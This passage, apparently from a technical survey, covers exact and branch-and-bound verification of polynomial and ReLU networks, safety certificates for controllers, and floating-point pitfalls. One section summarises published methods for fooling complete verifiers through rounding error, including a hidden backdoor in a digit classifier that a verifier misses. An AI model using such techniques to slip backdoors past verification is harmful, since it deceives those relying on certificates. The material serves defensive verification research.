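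Although V decreases on the disc, a trajectory that starts there could still leave it. On the circle of radius 1/2, V is at least 0.345, so the set where V ≤ 0.34 lies inside the disc, and no trajectory can leave this set. The set contains the disc of radius 0.3, so every trajectory that starts within 0.3 of the origin stays within 1/2 and converges to the origin.

Training cannot extend the proof to the disc of radius 1, because the velocity and acceleration are both zero at (1, 0). The object can therefore rest there too, and the rate of change of any V is zero there.

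Exactness matters near the resting point at the origin, because the rate approaches zero there. A solver that works with a numerical tolerance cannot distinguish a slightly negative rate from zero, so it has to leave out a small ball around the origin. An exact solver only has to exclude the origin itself.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety rather than convergence. It is a function h that is at most zero on all the starting states, positive on all the unsafe states, and decreasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts with h ≤ 0 can never reach an unsafe state, because h would have to increase through zero. In the example, h = V − 0.34 is a barrier certificate if the object starts within 0.3 of the origin and every state at distance 1/2 or more is unsafe. Each of the three conditions is one query with a single quantifier block.

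### Learning a certificate in a loop

To ask whether any weights make V a Lyapunov function, we put the weights under ∃ and the states under ∀. With two state variables and the nine weights of three squaring units, the bound from the section on quantifier blocks raises the number of polynomials to the power 10 · 3 = 30. For checking one given V, the exponent is 3. Alternating between training and checking replaces the harder question with a series of easier ones. Alessandro Abate and his co-authors introduced such a loop in 2020 for Lyapunov functions with polynomial activations. A numerical program trains V on sampled states, and an SMT solver such as Z3 either proves the conditions on the whole region or returns a counterexample for further training. Their tool Fossil, published in 2021, also produces barrier certificates.

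The learning step may use any heuristic, since the final proof does not depend on how V was found and an error in learning only slows the search. But the loop may run forever, and its failure to find a certificate does not prove that none exists.

The checks quickly become harder as the number of state variables grows. If V has two squaring layers and the controlled system has cubic equations, V has degree 4 and its rate of change has degree 6. On a ball, the cell-count formula from the section on two inputs then gives at most 1,513 cells for two state variables, about 4.4 million for three and about 13 trillion for four. In a discrete-time system, the condition compares V at the next state with V at the current one. Computing V at the next state composes V with the system's cubic equations, so the degree rises to 4 · 3 = 12.

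This early work used networks only as certificates, not as controllers. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, review others' extensions of the method to network controllers. In continuous time, some groups trained certificates without verifying them, and the verified cases covered only linear controllers with a single layer. Teuber et al. report that related work on safety over unlimited time had not handled networks of more than 30 units in similar settings, and they attribute much of the difficulty to using SMT solvers directly.

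### A polynomial safety condition for a ReLU controller

Teuber and colleagues avoid learning a certificate by reusing one that control theorists have already proved. Suppose a car follows another at distance p (in metres) and closes in at speed v (in metres per second), and its brakes can reduce v by 5 metres per second each second. Stopping the approach takes v²/10 metres, so full braking prevents a crash exactly when 10p > v². A controller that chooses a new acceleration a once per second is safe if the inequality still holds a second later:

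10(p − v − a/2) > (v + a)².

This condition applies when v ≥ 5, which ensures that the car is still closing in at the end of the second. Slower approaches need a similar condition. If the network satisfies the relevant condition in every state where 10p > v², then 10p > v² still holds after every later second. A solver can therefore prove safety over unlimited time by checking a single evaluation of the network across all these states.

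Their method VerSAILLE generates such questions systematically. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that describes all the actions known to be safe, and a proof of their safety in differential dynamic logic (a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion). An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the proof into a formula that relates states to permitted actions. VerSAILLE then checks whether the network can ever choose an action outside the formula. If it cannot, the system is proven safe. If it can, the system may still be safe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

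The resulting formulas contain polynomials, whereas fast verifiers for ReLU networks accept only linear constraints. Putting every ReLU unit into an SMT solver as a variable would be exact but hopeless for hundreds of units. The second method, Mosaic, combines the two kinds of program in three steps:

1. It encloses each nonlinear polynomial constraint between piecewise linear ones.
2. It splits the input space into pieces and gives a linear verifier one query for each.
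3. When the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic takes the whole region around it on which the network is linear and passes the original polynomial constraints on this region to an SMT solver.

In the car example, suppose the network computes a = −5 + ReLU(p/20 − v/4), for p up to 200 and v between 5 and 40. Where the ReLU is zero, the car brakes fully, and the condition simplifies to 10p > v². A linear verifier might bound v² between 50v − 625 and 45v − 200. At p = 80 and v = 25, these bounds are 625 and 925 while 10p is 800, so the verifier cannot rule out that 10p > v² holds at the start of the second and fails at the end. The SMT solver then receives the exact constraints 10p > v² and 10p ≤ v² and rejects them immediately.

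Where the ReLU is active, let w = p/20 − v/4 be its value. Substituting a = w − 5 and p = 20w + 5v turns the safety condition into

205w + 50v > (v + w)².

Since 20w + 5v ≤ 200, the sum v + w is at most 40, so the right side is at most 40(v + w) and the condition holds. The network is therefore safe for all these states.

On each region, a ReLU network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so the SMT solver never needs more variables than the network has inputs. The same is true of a polynomial network in composed form, but its degree can double at every layer, while the number of regions in a ReLU network can double with every unit.

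For a formula with M atomic constraints (single equations or inequalities) and a network with N ReLU units and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues bound Mosaic's running time by 2^(M + N + 2^I). Encoding everything for CAD would give a bound of 2^(M + 2^(N+I)). With 112 constraints, 270 units and three inputs, Mosaic's exponent is 390, while the exponent for CAD has 83 digits. These are worst-case bounds, and actual times are far lower. Mosaic's bound is still doubly exponential in the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers with few inputs but not images.

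### Collision avoidance

Their main test was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and recommends one of nine advisories to the pilot. The previous advisory determines which network is used. The researchers considered intruders in level flight at relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, with the pilot's own aircraft moving vertically at up to 100 feet per second and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done.

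| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
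| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The times are from a laptop processor. In one counterexample, the network's advice switches from climb to descend while the pilot is climbing, and a near collision occurs six seconds later. For the unsafe networks, most of the time went into listing every region with a counterexample. An engineer could use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

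Proving "do not climb" safe required the exact step, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples. A naive rewriting of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic produced about 19,000 by splitting the input space and handling all the unsafe outputs for each piece together. The two positive results hold only for level flight, since a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for those networks too.

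Two smaller experiments used the same tool. For adaptive cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either verify a network or list all its counterexamples. For steering a Zeppelin in changing wind, the researchers trained a controller that performed very well on average, then found it unsafe in large parts of the state space. The failures required gusts that had rarely occurred in tests with random wind.

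Teuber and colleagues suggest also using Mosaic to check learned barrier certificates, since these checks combine a network with polynomial conditions. Their implementation accepts only ReLU networks. Certificates or controllers with polynomial activations have no linear pieces for the linear verifier to work on, so the solver has to handle the composed polynomial directly.

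## Image classifiers and hybrid solvers: splitting the input region

SMT solvers still project polynomials, so they become impractical beyond a handful of variables. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, a colour image from CIFAR10 has 3,072 input values, and one from STL10 has 27,648. A generic margin of degree 4 in 784 inputs has more than 10³⁷⁴ critical points. Unless the network has a narrow first layer or quadratic margins over a ball, no algebraic procedure will finish. Branch and bound needs only a lower bound on the margin over a box, which it tightens by splitting the box, so it doesn't have to list cells or critical points.

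For each rival class, the program keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole input region. It searches each box for a low margin by gradient descent. If it finds a margin that is zero or negative, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it computes a lower bound on the margin over the box. If the bound is positive, it discards the box. If not, it splits the box and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the margin is positive everywhere. The verifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues always continues with the box that has the lowest bound and halves its widest side.

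### A convex function below the margin

The lower bound comes from α-convexification, a technique from global optimisation. For a box with sides from lᵢ to uᵢ, one adds to the margin B the term

α · Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

This works like the multiplier μ for a quadratic margin over a ball. The term is zero or negative inside the box, so the new function never exceeds B there. The new function is convex if α is at least −1/2 times the smallest eigenvalue of B's Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) anywhere in the box. Gradient descent then finds its global minimum, which is a lower bound for B.

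Take the small classifier on the square of half-width 0.08 around (0, 1). The Hessian of B is constant, with eigenvalues −16.18 and 6.18, so α = 8.1 is enough. With y as the displacement from (0, 1), the convex function is

0.1y₁² − 2y₁y₂ + 11.1y₂² − 8y₁ + 4y₂ + 0.8963.

Its minimum on the square is 0.0208, at the corner y = (0.08, −0.08), so the classifier is robust on the whole square and no splitting is needed. The bound is exact because the added term vanishes at the corners. Interval arithmetic on the five terms of B gives a lower bound of −0.325, which is too low to prove robustness.

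Elsewhere in the box the convex function can lie below B by up to αnε², where n is the number of inputs and ε the half-width. Splitting reduces this gap very slowly in high dimensions. Halving one of 784 sides reduces the gap by about 0.1%. Halving the gap takes 523 such splits in a row, so in the worst case the program would examine 2⁵²³ boxes. The method is therefore practical only when the first bound is already nearly tight.

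For higher degrees the Hessian changes from point to point. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound each of its entries over the box by interval arithmetic and combine the bounds into a single matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at most that of every Hessian in the box. They then set α to half of this matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue. For STL10 the matrix would have about 764 million entries, so the program never stores it. Instead, it finds the eigenvalue with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Because of the network's structure, the program can compute each product in time proportional to the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. The program computes α once per rival class and reuses it for every box.

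### Results on MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10

The smallest networks had degree 2 and 16 hidden units, so the verifier could be compared with Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the global minimum of quadratic functions to within a tolerance. The network correctly classified 460 of the first 1,000 CIFAR10 test images. With each colour value allowed to change by 1/255, both programs verified 277 of these and found counterexamples for the other 183. The verifier took about one second on average and Gurobi took 250. On STL10, Gurobi ran out of memory, while the verifier decided all but three of 362 images. Gurobi did better at large radii. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, it decided every image, whereas the verifier left 12 of 961 undecided within its limit of 60 seconds per problem.

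Convolutional networks of degree 2 and 4 were more accurate. The table gives percentages of all test images. "Not refuted" is the share for which the search found no counterexample, so no verifier could have certified more than this. DeepT-Fast is a verifier that bounds the layers with zonotopes.

| Data | Degree | ε | Accuracy | Interval bounds | DeepT-Fast | α-convexification | Not refuted | Seconds (α) |
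|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 98.6 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 50 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 98.6 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 69 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 1/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 136 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 2/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 89 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 1/255 | 62.6 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 275 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 2/255 | 62.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 224 |
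| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 38.1 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 2,481 |

Interval bounds verified none of the images, although the paper proves that branch and bound with interval bounds also converges in the limit. That guarantee helps little when the first bound is loose and there are hundreds of sides to split.

The method weakens as the degree grows, because interval errors in the Hessian accumulate from layer to layer and make α much too large. On MNIST, it verified 88.0% of images out of a possible 91.1% for a fully connected network of degree 5 with 81 hidden units, but only 0.6% out of a possible 91.6% for one of degree 8 with 70 units. β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ReLU networks, verified 73.5% out of a possible 91.1% on a ReLU network with as many nonlinear layers as the degree-8 network and about as many parameters. Because the networks differ, it is fairer to compare how far each verifier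 falls short of the possible figure, which is 91.0 percentage points for the polynomial verifier at degree 8 and 17.6 for β-CROWN. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say they are far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks.

Fewer inputs help here too. They trained the same degree-4 architecture on STL10 images at three resolutions and tested each with ε = 1/255. At 96 by 96 pixels the verifier certified 4.8% of the images, of a possible 10.6%, and at 32 by 32 it certified 17.9% of a possible 18.0%. Accuracy fell only from 35.1% to 31.8%. They attribute the gain to more robust features at low resolution. Another likely cause is that n is nine times smaller in the gap αnε².

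### Complete, except when the minimum is zero

If the smallest value of the margin is positive, the gap eventually falls below it as the boxes shrink, and the program discards every box. If the smallest value is negative, the margin is negative on a whole neighbourhood, and the search eventually reaches a point in it. If the smallest value is exactly zero and the margin is zero only at isolated irrational points, the program can do neither and would split for ever.

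The implementation therefore also stops when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and uses the sign of the upper bound to decide whether the property holds. For the one-input margin 2(2x² − 1)², which is zero only at ±1/√2, the upper bound stays positive, so the program wrongly reports the property as verified. It can make the same mistake when the true minimum is slightly negative, such as −5·10⁻⁷.

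Unfinished iterations are a second source of error. Gradient descent that stops early returns a value above the convex function's minimum, which is not a valid lower bound. The power method approaches its eigenvalue from below, so α can be slightly too small. A verifier can easily fix the first problem by taking the tangent plane at the point where the descent stopped and computing its minimum over the box. The convex function lies above this plane, so the plane's minimum is a valid lower bound.

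If the radius is chosen without regard to the network, the minimum is almost never exactly zero. Exact zeros matter when the problem itself produces them, as with sums of squares or a Lyapunov condition at the equilibrium, and only algebraic methods can settle these cases. Branch and bound also cannot return an exact irrational counterexample or a formula in an unknown, such as the condition c ≤ 1 on a bias.

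### Bernstein bounds

Another way to bound a polynomial over a box uses its Bernstein coefficients. On the interval [0, 1], one can write any polynomial of degree d as

b₀·(1 − x)^d + … + b_k·C(d, k)·x^k·(1 − x)^(d−k) + … + b_d·x^d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The functions multiplying the b's are never negative on the interval and add up to 1. The value of the polynomial is therefore a weighted average of the b's and lies between the smallest and the largest. Other intervals work the same way after rescaling. The following table applies this to 8x⁴ − 8x² + 21/10, the two-layer Chebyshev network with a bias of 11/10, whose smallest value is 1/10.

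| Interval | Bernstein coefficients | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.1, 2.1, 0.767, −1.9, 2.1 | split |
| 0 to 1/2 | 2.1, 2.1, 1.767, 1.1, 0.6 | positive |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.233, 0.1, 2.1 | split |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.6, 0.35, 0.142, 0.0375, 0.131 | positive |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.131, 0.225, 0.517, 1.1, 2.1 | positive |

Two splits prove positivity on [0, 1], and the polynomial is even, so the same holds on [−1, 0].

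With n variables, each of degree up to d, there are (d + 1)ⁿ coefficients. That is 6,561 for four inputs and degree 8, about 3.5 billion for ten inputs, and far too many to compute for images. Fatnassi and Shoukry first cut the region so that no variable changes sign within a piece. They then use a known monotonicity rule to find the smallest and largest coefficients in about 2(d + 1)² steps, regardless of the number of variables. That step count can hold only for a polynomial with few terms, since reading a dense one takes longer. Pixel values are never negative, so they need no cuts, but a box around the origin must be cut into 2ⁿ pieces.

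### Pruning first, exact solving last

The solver *PolyARBerNN* looks for a point in a box where several polynomials are all zero or negative. For each region, it picks a polynomial and computes its Bernstein bounds. If the polynomial is positive throughout, the region contains no solution and the solver drops it. If the bounds are inconclusive, the solver encloses the polynomial between two convex quadratic functions. There is no solution where the lower function is positive, and that polynomial's constraint holds where the upper function is negative. The solver repeats this until every undecided region has a volume below a chosen threshold, then passes the remaining regions to Z3 or Yices.

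For the small classifier with the disc of radius 1/10, the search starts from the enclosing square. Bernstein bounds prove that B > 0 on three of its four quarters. Splitting the fourth quarter once more leaves two undecided squares of side 1/20, which together cover an eighth of the original area. The exact solver only has to show that these two squares contain no point of the disc with B ≤ 0.

A small neural network chooses for each region whether to try the lower quadratic, try the upper quadratic or split the region. Its only inputs are the Bernstein bounds on the polynomial and on its gradient. Fatnassi and Shoukry trained it on 50,000 samples from random quadratics in two variables, and it picked the best action in 80% of seven-variable cases. A poor choice wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong, so the solver stays sound and complete as long as the exact solver finishes.

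Whether the exact solver can finish depends on the size of the remaining regions, and in many dimensions a region with a small volume can still be wide. A box in 200 variables with volume 10⁻⁶ can have sides of length 0.93. The companion optimiser, which could in principle minimise a margin, has the same problem. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 2ω√n·ε^(1/n), where n is the number of variables, ω bounds the slope and ε is the volume threshold. With 70 variables and ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 13.7ω, which is more than the function can vary across a unit box.

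### The hundredfold speed-up

The abstract of *PolyARBerNN* claims a speed-up of 100 over Z3 8.9, Yices 2.6 and PVS, a theorem prover with a Bernstein library. The tests against Z3 and Yices used systems of one, five or ten constraints, with a limit of one hour. One series had two variables and degrees up to 1,000, and the other had degree 30 and up to 200 variables. *PolyARBerNN* solved every system, while Z3 and Yices timed out on the larger ones. It took about 20 seconds to solve ten constraints in 200 variables, a reported speed-up of 200. That figure is roughly the one-hour limit divided by 20 seconds, so the true factor is unknown and may be far larger. Z3 and Yices also failed to finish within 60 seconds on a control problem with five variables, 12 constraints and degree 82.

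The test polynomials must have been very sparse, because a dense polynomial of degree 30 in 200 variables has more than 10³⁷ terms. Margin polynomials of fully connected networks are dense, so these results provide little evidence about them. The ratio of running times in the comparison with PVS also varied widely, from 1.2 to 484 on seven standard problems, and exceeded 100 on only one.

Fatnassi and Shoukry did not test against cvc5 or the recent variants of Z3, so the paper does not establish the speedup over current solvers. Their solver probably still has an advantage at very high degree, because the newer solvers still compute discriminants, and the discriminant of a degree-1,000 polynomial can have degree 999,000. The old measurements are a poor guide to how the solvers compare on the low-degree problems typical of SMT-LIB.

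Later work from the same group applies Bernstein polynomials to ReLU networks. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) encloses each ReLU between two polynomials and passes the polynomial bounds from layer to layer on a GPU. The degree of the bounds doubles with each layer, and memory use grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) replaces the n-dimensional arrays of coefficients with two-dimensional ones to avoid this exponential growth in memory. For a polynomial network, the same method would need no enclosing polynomials, and the Bernstein coefficients would be exact at every layer.

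The 2026 critical-point method of Alexandr and colleagues is a different kind of successor to the verifier for image classifiers. It is exact but limited to problems with few inputs or a special structure.

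## Trained weights: rounding, large coefficients and checkable proofs

An exact procedure answers a question about the polynomial defined by a trained network's stored floating-point weights. Because the computer that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation, the deployed network computes a slightly different function, and the answer may not hold for that function. The software that produces the answer can also contain errors.

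### How long the coefficients become

A floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two. In single precision, a common format for trained weights, the whole number has at most 24 bits. Every weight is thus a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can write the network's polynomial exactly.

The coefficients grow with depth because multiplying two numbers adds their lengths. With one hidden layer of squaring units, every term in a coefficient is a product of three weights, two from the squared unit and one from the output layer. A second hidden layer raises this to seven, because squaring doubles the three and the next layer adds one. The table assumes that every weight and bias is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ between −1 and 1. The last column includes the extra bits that can come from summing the terms, for a margin with ten inputs and ten units in each hidden layer.

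| Hidden squaring layers | Weights multiplied in each term | Bits from the products | Upper bound on the coefficient length, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 72 | 84 |
| 2 | 7 | 168 | 193 |
| 3 | 15 | 360 | 412 |

With ten layers, each product would contain 2,047 weights and need about 49,000 bits. Coefficients get longer still when the weights differ greatly in size. A weight just below 2⁻¹⁰ can have its last bit at 2⁻³⁴, ten places further than a weight just below 1. With three layers, those ten extra bits are counted 15 times, which adds 150 bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits before deployment shortens the products to 24, 56 and 120 bits for one, two and three layers.

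Longer coefficients don't change the number of cells or critical points, but they slow down the arithmetic and lengthen the intermediate results. The timings in the section on critical points were for polynomials of degree 4 with six-bit coefficients. A trained network with two squaring layers also has degree 4, but its coefficients are about 28 times as long. If the number of primes msolve uses grows in proportion to coefficient length, the seven-variable run would take almost three days instead of 8,800 seconds, and the eight-variable run 19 months instead of three weeks.

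The single equation for the robustness radius of a quadratic margin also becomes large. With 784 inputs it has degree 1,568, and its coefficients contain products of up to 1,568 entries of the matrix A. If the entries have 72 bits, the coefficients reach about 113,000 bits. Certifying a fixed radius avoids this when the margin has slack. A program can round A, the gradient and the margin at the input to multiples of 2⁻²⁰, then subtract the largest error the rounding could cause from the certified margin. On a ball of radius 0.28, that error is less than 0.00004.

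### The order of additions

Each floating-point addition or multiplication returns the representable number nearest to the true result. In single precision, the error is at most 2⁻²⁴ of the result, except for numbers too close to zero for the format. These small errors can still have large effects, which can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 bits and rounds to 2²⁴.

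Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this effect against MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that uses an optimisation solver. Their network has one input and a unit whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where the weight ω is at least 2⁵⁴ (the attack targets double precision, which has 53 significant bits). The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solvers evidently lost the 1 to rounding and returned the result that every input belongs to the same class. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 parameter settings with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and all three solvers were wrong every time.

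A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which brings typical weights down to about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. At ω = 2⁵⁴ this version misled all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases, and at larger values it always did. They then built the unit into a digit classifier as a backdoor. The backdoor switches on when the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05, and the verifier does not detect it. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect others to be possible.

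An exact verifier would not make this mistake, because it gets 1 in either order, but an attacker can still target the deployed network. For example, a unit might compute 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1. Its exact value is 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that the unit never affects the output. If the deployed network adds from left to right in single precision, the value is −1, which later layers can amplify until the class changes. Hardware that adds in another order may get 0, so tests on one machine may not show what happens on another. A correct bound on the exact output therefore does not guarantee how the deployed network behaves, even if the verifier accounts for all of its own rounding.

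### Attacks on ordinary networks

Rounding can defeat a robustness certificate even when the weights are not malicious. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 in the usual way and chose only the inputs. They took 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify had certified and darkened each one until a further darkening of at most 10⁻⁷ of the original brightness would have lost the certificate. The verifier then supplied a point in the allowed region where the margin was almost zero. Starting from that point, they made random changes of at most 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel until rounding pushed the margin below zero.

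They attacked five ways of computing the convolutions in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, and found a misclassified image inside the certified region in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the point from the verifier was already misclassified without any random changes. Many of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time, so 82 probably understates the problem for images near the limit, though ordinary test images rarely lie that close to it.

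Such inputs exist for any continuous network that does not assign every input to one class, so polynomial networks are vulnerable too. Looser verifiers are harder to attack this way. CROWN, which only computes a lower bound on the margin, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still got a wrong result from it by using a network whose weights they chose for that purpose.

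### Adding the rounding error to the margin

A proven bound on the rounding error extends an exact certificate to the deployed network. Consider the small classifier on the disc of radius 1/10 around (0, 1). In any order of addition, each term of a score passes through at most ten roundings. Computing a hidden unit takes up to three, squaring doubles them to six, and the squaring itself, the output weight and two additions contribute four more. The error in a score is therefore at most about 10·2⁻²⁴ times the value the score would have if all its terms were positive. On the disc, |x₁| ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ 1.1, so these values are at most 18.34 and 17.81. Together, the two errors can change the margin by at most

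36.15 · 10 · 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.000022.

The certificate in the section on quadratic margins proved that the exact margin is at least 9/178, about 0.051. The deployed classifier is therefore robust on the disc in single precision. The same calculation for other number formats gives:

| Format | Bits | Bound on the error in the margin | Certified on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 53 | 4·10⁻¹⁴ | yes |
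| Single precision | 24 | 0.000022 | yes |
| Half precision | 11 | 0.18 | no |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.5 | no |

Larger networks involve more roundings because they sum more terms. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, a term can pass through about 1,670 roundings, and the error bound in single precision is about 0.0001 times the all-positive score. The bound also accounts for the rounding error in the unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1, because that unit's all-positive value is about 33 million and its error bound exceeds 1.

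Jia and Rinard warn that checking a slightly larger radius with a floating-point verifier, or demanding a slightly larger margin, gives no guarantee, because the verifier's error is unknown. The calculation above gives a guarantee because the lower bound on the margin is exact. The guarantee covers implementations that use ordinary additions and multiplications in any order. Winograd convolutions use different formulas and need their own bound.

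Another remedy is to remove the rounding error. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding the result to the nearest multiple removes any error. For shallow polynomial networks, plain integers are enough. For example, a network might take images of 784 8-bit pixels and have 8-bit weights, no biases and one hidden layer of 100 squaring units. Its scores never exceed 8.5·10¹⁸, so they fit in 64-bit integers and the deployed network computes exactly the polynomial that the verifier analysed. A second squaring layer would need about twice as many bits.

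### Properties that hold only just

A rounding bound proves that the deployed network is robust only if the exact margin exceeds the bound. The robustness radius of the small classifier is 0.1050011, so an exact procedure correctly certifies radius 0.105. But the smallest margin on that disc is about 0.000011, half the rounding bound for single precision. The deployed network is probably still robust there, because neighbouring single-precision numbers near the scores are about 0.000001 apart, but the rounding bound does not prove it. At radius 0.10499, the margin is ten times larger and exceeds the bound, so the proof succeeds.

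When a property holds or fails only because of an equality, the exact answer can differ from the answer for the deployed network. For example, in exact arithmetic the one-input output 2(2x² − 1)² is not positive for every x, because it is zero at ±1/√2. Neither number is representable in single precision, and even the inputs nearest to them give a rounded value of x² different from 1/2. Computed layer by layer, the output is never smaller than 2⁻⁴⁷, so it is always positive in the deployed network.

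The stability proof for the controller in the section on SMT solvers has the opposite problem, because it holds in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The controller computes the acceleration −x₁ − x₂ + x₁² by squaring x₁, x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1. Suppose the object is at rest at position x₁ = 10⁻⁸. In single precision, the last two sums round to 1 and −1, and their squares cancel. The acceleration should be about −10⁻⁸, but the computed one is 0 or 10⁻¹⁶, depending on the order of the additions. The object therefore does not return to the origin as the proof guarantees. Only a weaker statement can hold after rounding, such as convergence to a small ball around the origin. An exact solver can prove that the Lyapunov function decreases by more than the rounding error outside this ball.

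### Procedures proved correct

Computer algebra systems and solvers for real arithmetic are large programs that sometimes give wrong answers. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* compared its verified procedure with Redlog, Z3, the Wolfram Engine and SMT-RAT on 378 benchmark problems and found inconsistencies in some of these tools. One difficulty, according to Kremer and Brandt (2021), is that lifting with Lazard's projection needs algebraic algorithms that neither the SMT solvers nor any stand-alone library offered.

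One response is to prove the procedure itself correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Tan and Platzer, 2023) reviews these efforts. Cohen and Mahboubi verified Tarski's original procedure in the proof assistant Coq. Mahboubi also implemented CAD in Coq but did not prove it correct. By 2023, researchers had fully verified CAD only for one variable, in Isabelle and PVS.

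Kosaian and colleagues added a complete procedure for any number of variables, with about 8,500 lines of Isabelle code. Like Tarski's procedure, it splits into cases by the signs of the coefficients. To decide whether x·y² > 0 or y² + x² > 0 holds for every x, it considers y² > 0, y² = 0 and the impossible case y² < 0. The number of cases grows quickly, and they regard the result as mainly a theoretical contribution. They see a trade-off between an algorithm's speed and the feasibility of verifying it. No verified complete procedure is therefore close to the speed of the programs in the earlier sections.

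### Checking the answer instead of the program

A program's correctness doesn't matter if one can check each of its answers independently. Counterexamples are easy to check. For the claim that the small classifier is robust at radius 0.11, the solver returned the counterexample (0.1, 0.96). The hidden units hold 2.02 and 2.26 before squaring, and the scores are 15.2684 and 15.2956, so the network outputs the second class. The squared distance from (0, 1) is 0.0116, which is less than 0.11² = 0.0121. One can also run the deployed network on this point, and the score difference of 0.0272 is far larger than any rounding error in single precision. A counterexample with irrational coordinates is harder to check because it requires exact arithmetic with algebraic numbers.

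A proof that no counterexample exists must cover every point of the region, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The certificate with μ = 50 from the section on quadratic margins, for example, amounts to a single identity in the displacement y from (0, 1):

B = 42(y₁ − (y₂ + 4)/42)² + (2225/42)(y₂ + 16/445)² + 9/178 + 50(1/100 − y₁² − y₂²).

The squares are never negative, and neither is the last term on the disc of radius 1/10, so B is at least 9/178 there. A checker only has to expand the right side and compare six coefficients, regardless of how the identity was found.

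leanprover's *sos* now finds such identities in Lean, another proof assistant, using a method by John Harrison. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Lean users asked for such a tool, and one suggested porting Harrison's method as easier to implement than CAD. The tool searches for the squares with a floating-point optimiser, rounds the result to rational numbers, and has Lean's kernel, the small core that checks all proofs, verify the exact identity. An error in the optimiser can therefore make the search fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

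The search can fail when a property only barely holds. It accepts only rational coefficients, so it fails if every suitable identity contains √2. The tool needs an optional extended search to handle Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², which is never negative but is not a sum of squares. By default, the search tries only one degree for the squares. A polynomial that is strictly positive on a ball always has an identity of this kind, but the required degree may be high.

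Matrix size also limits the search. To write a polynomial of degree 8 in ten inputs as a sum of squares, the search uses a symmetric matrix with 1,001 rows, one for each monomial of degree at most 4. For degree 4 in 784 inputs, the matrix has 308,505 rows and nearly 48 billion distinct entries. For a quadratic margin in 784 inputs, it has only 785 rows.

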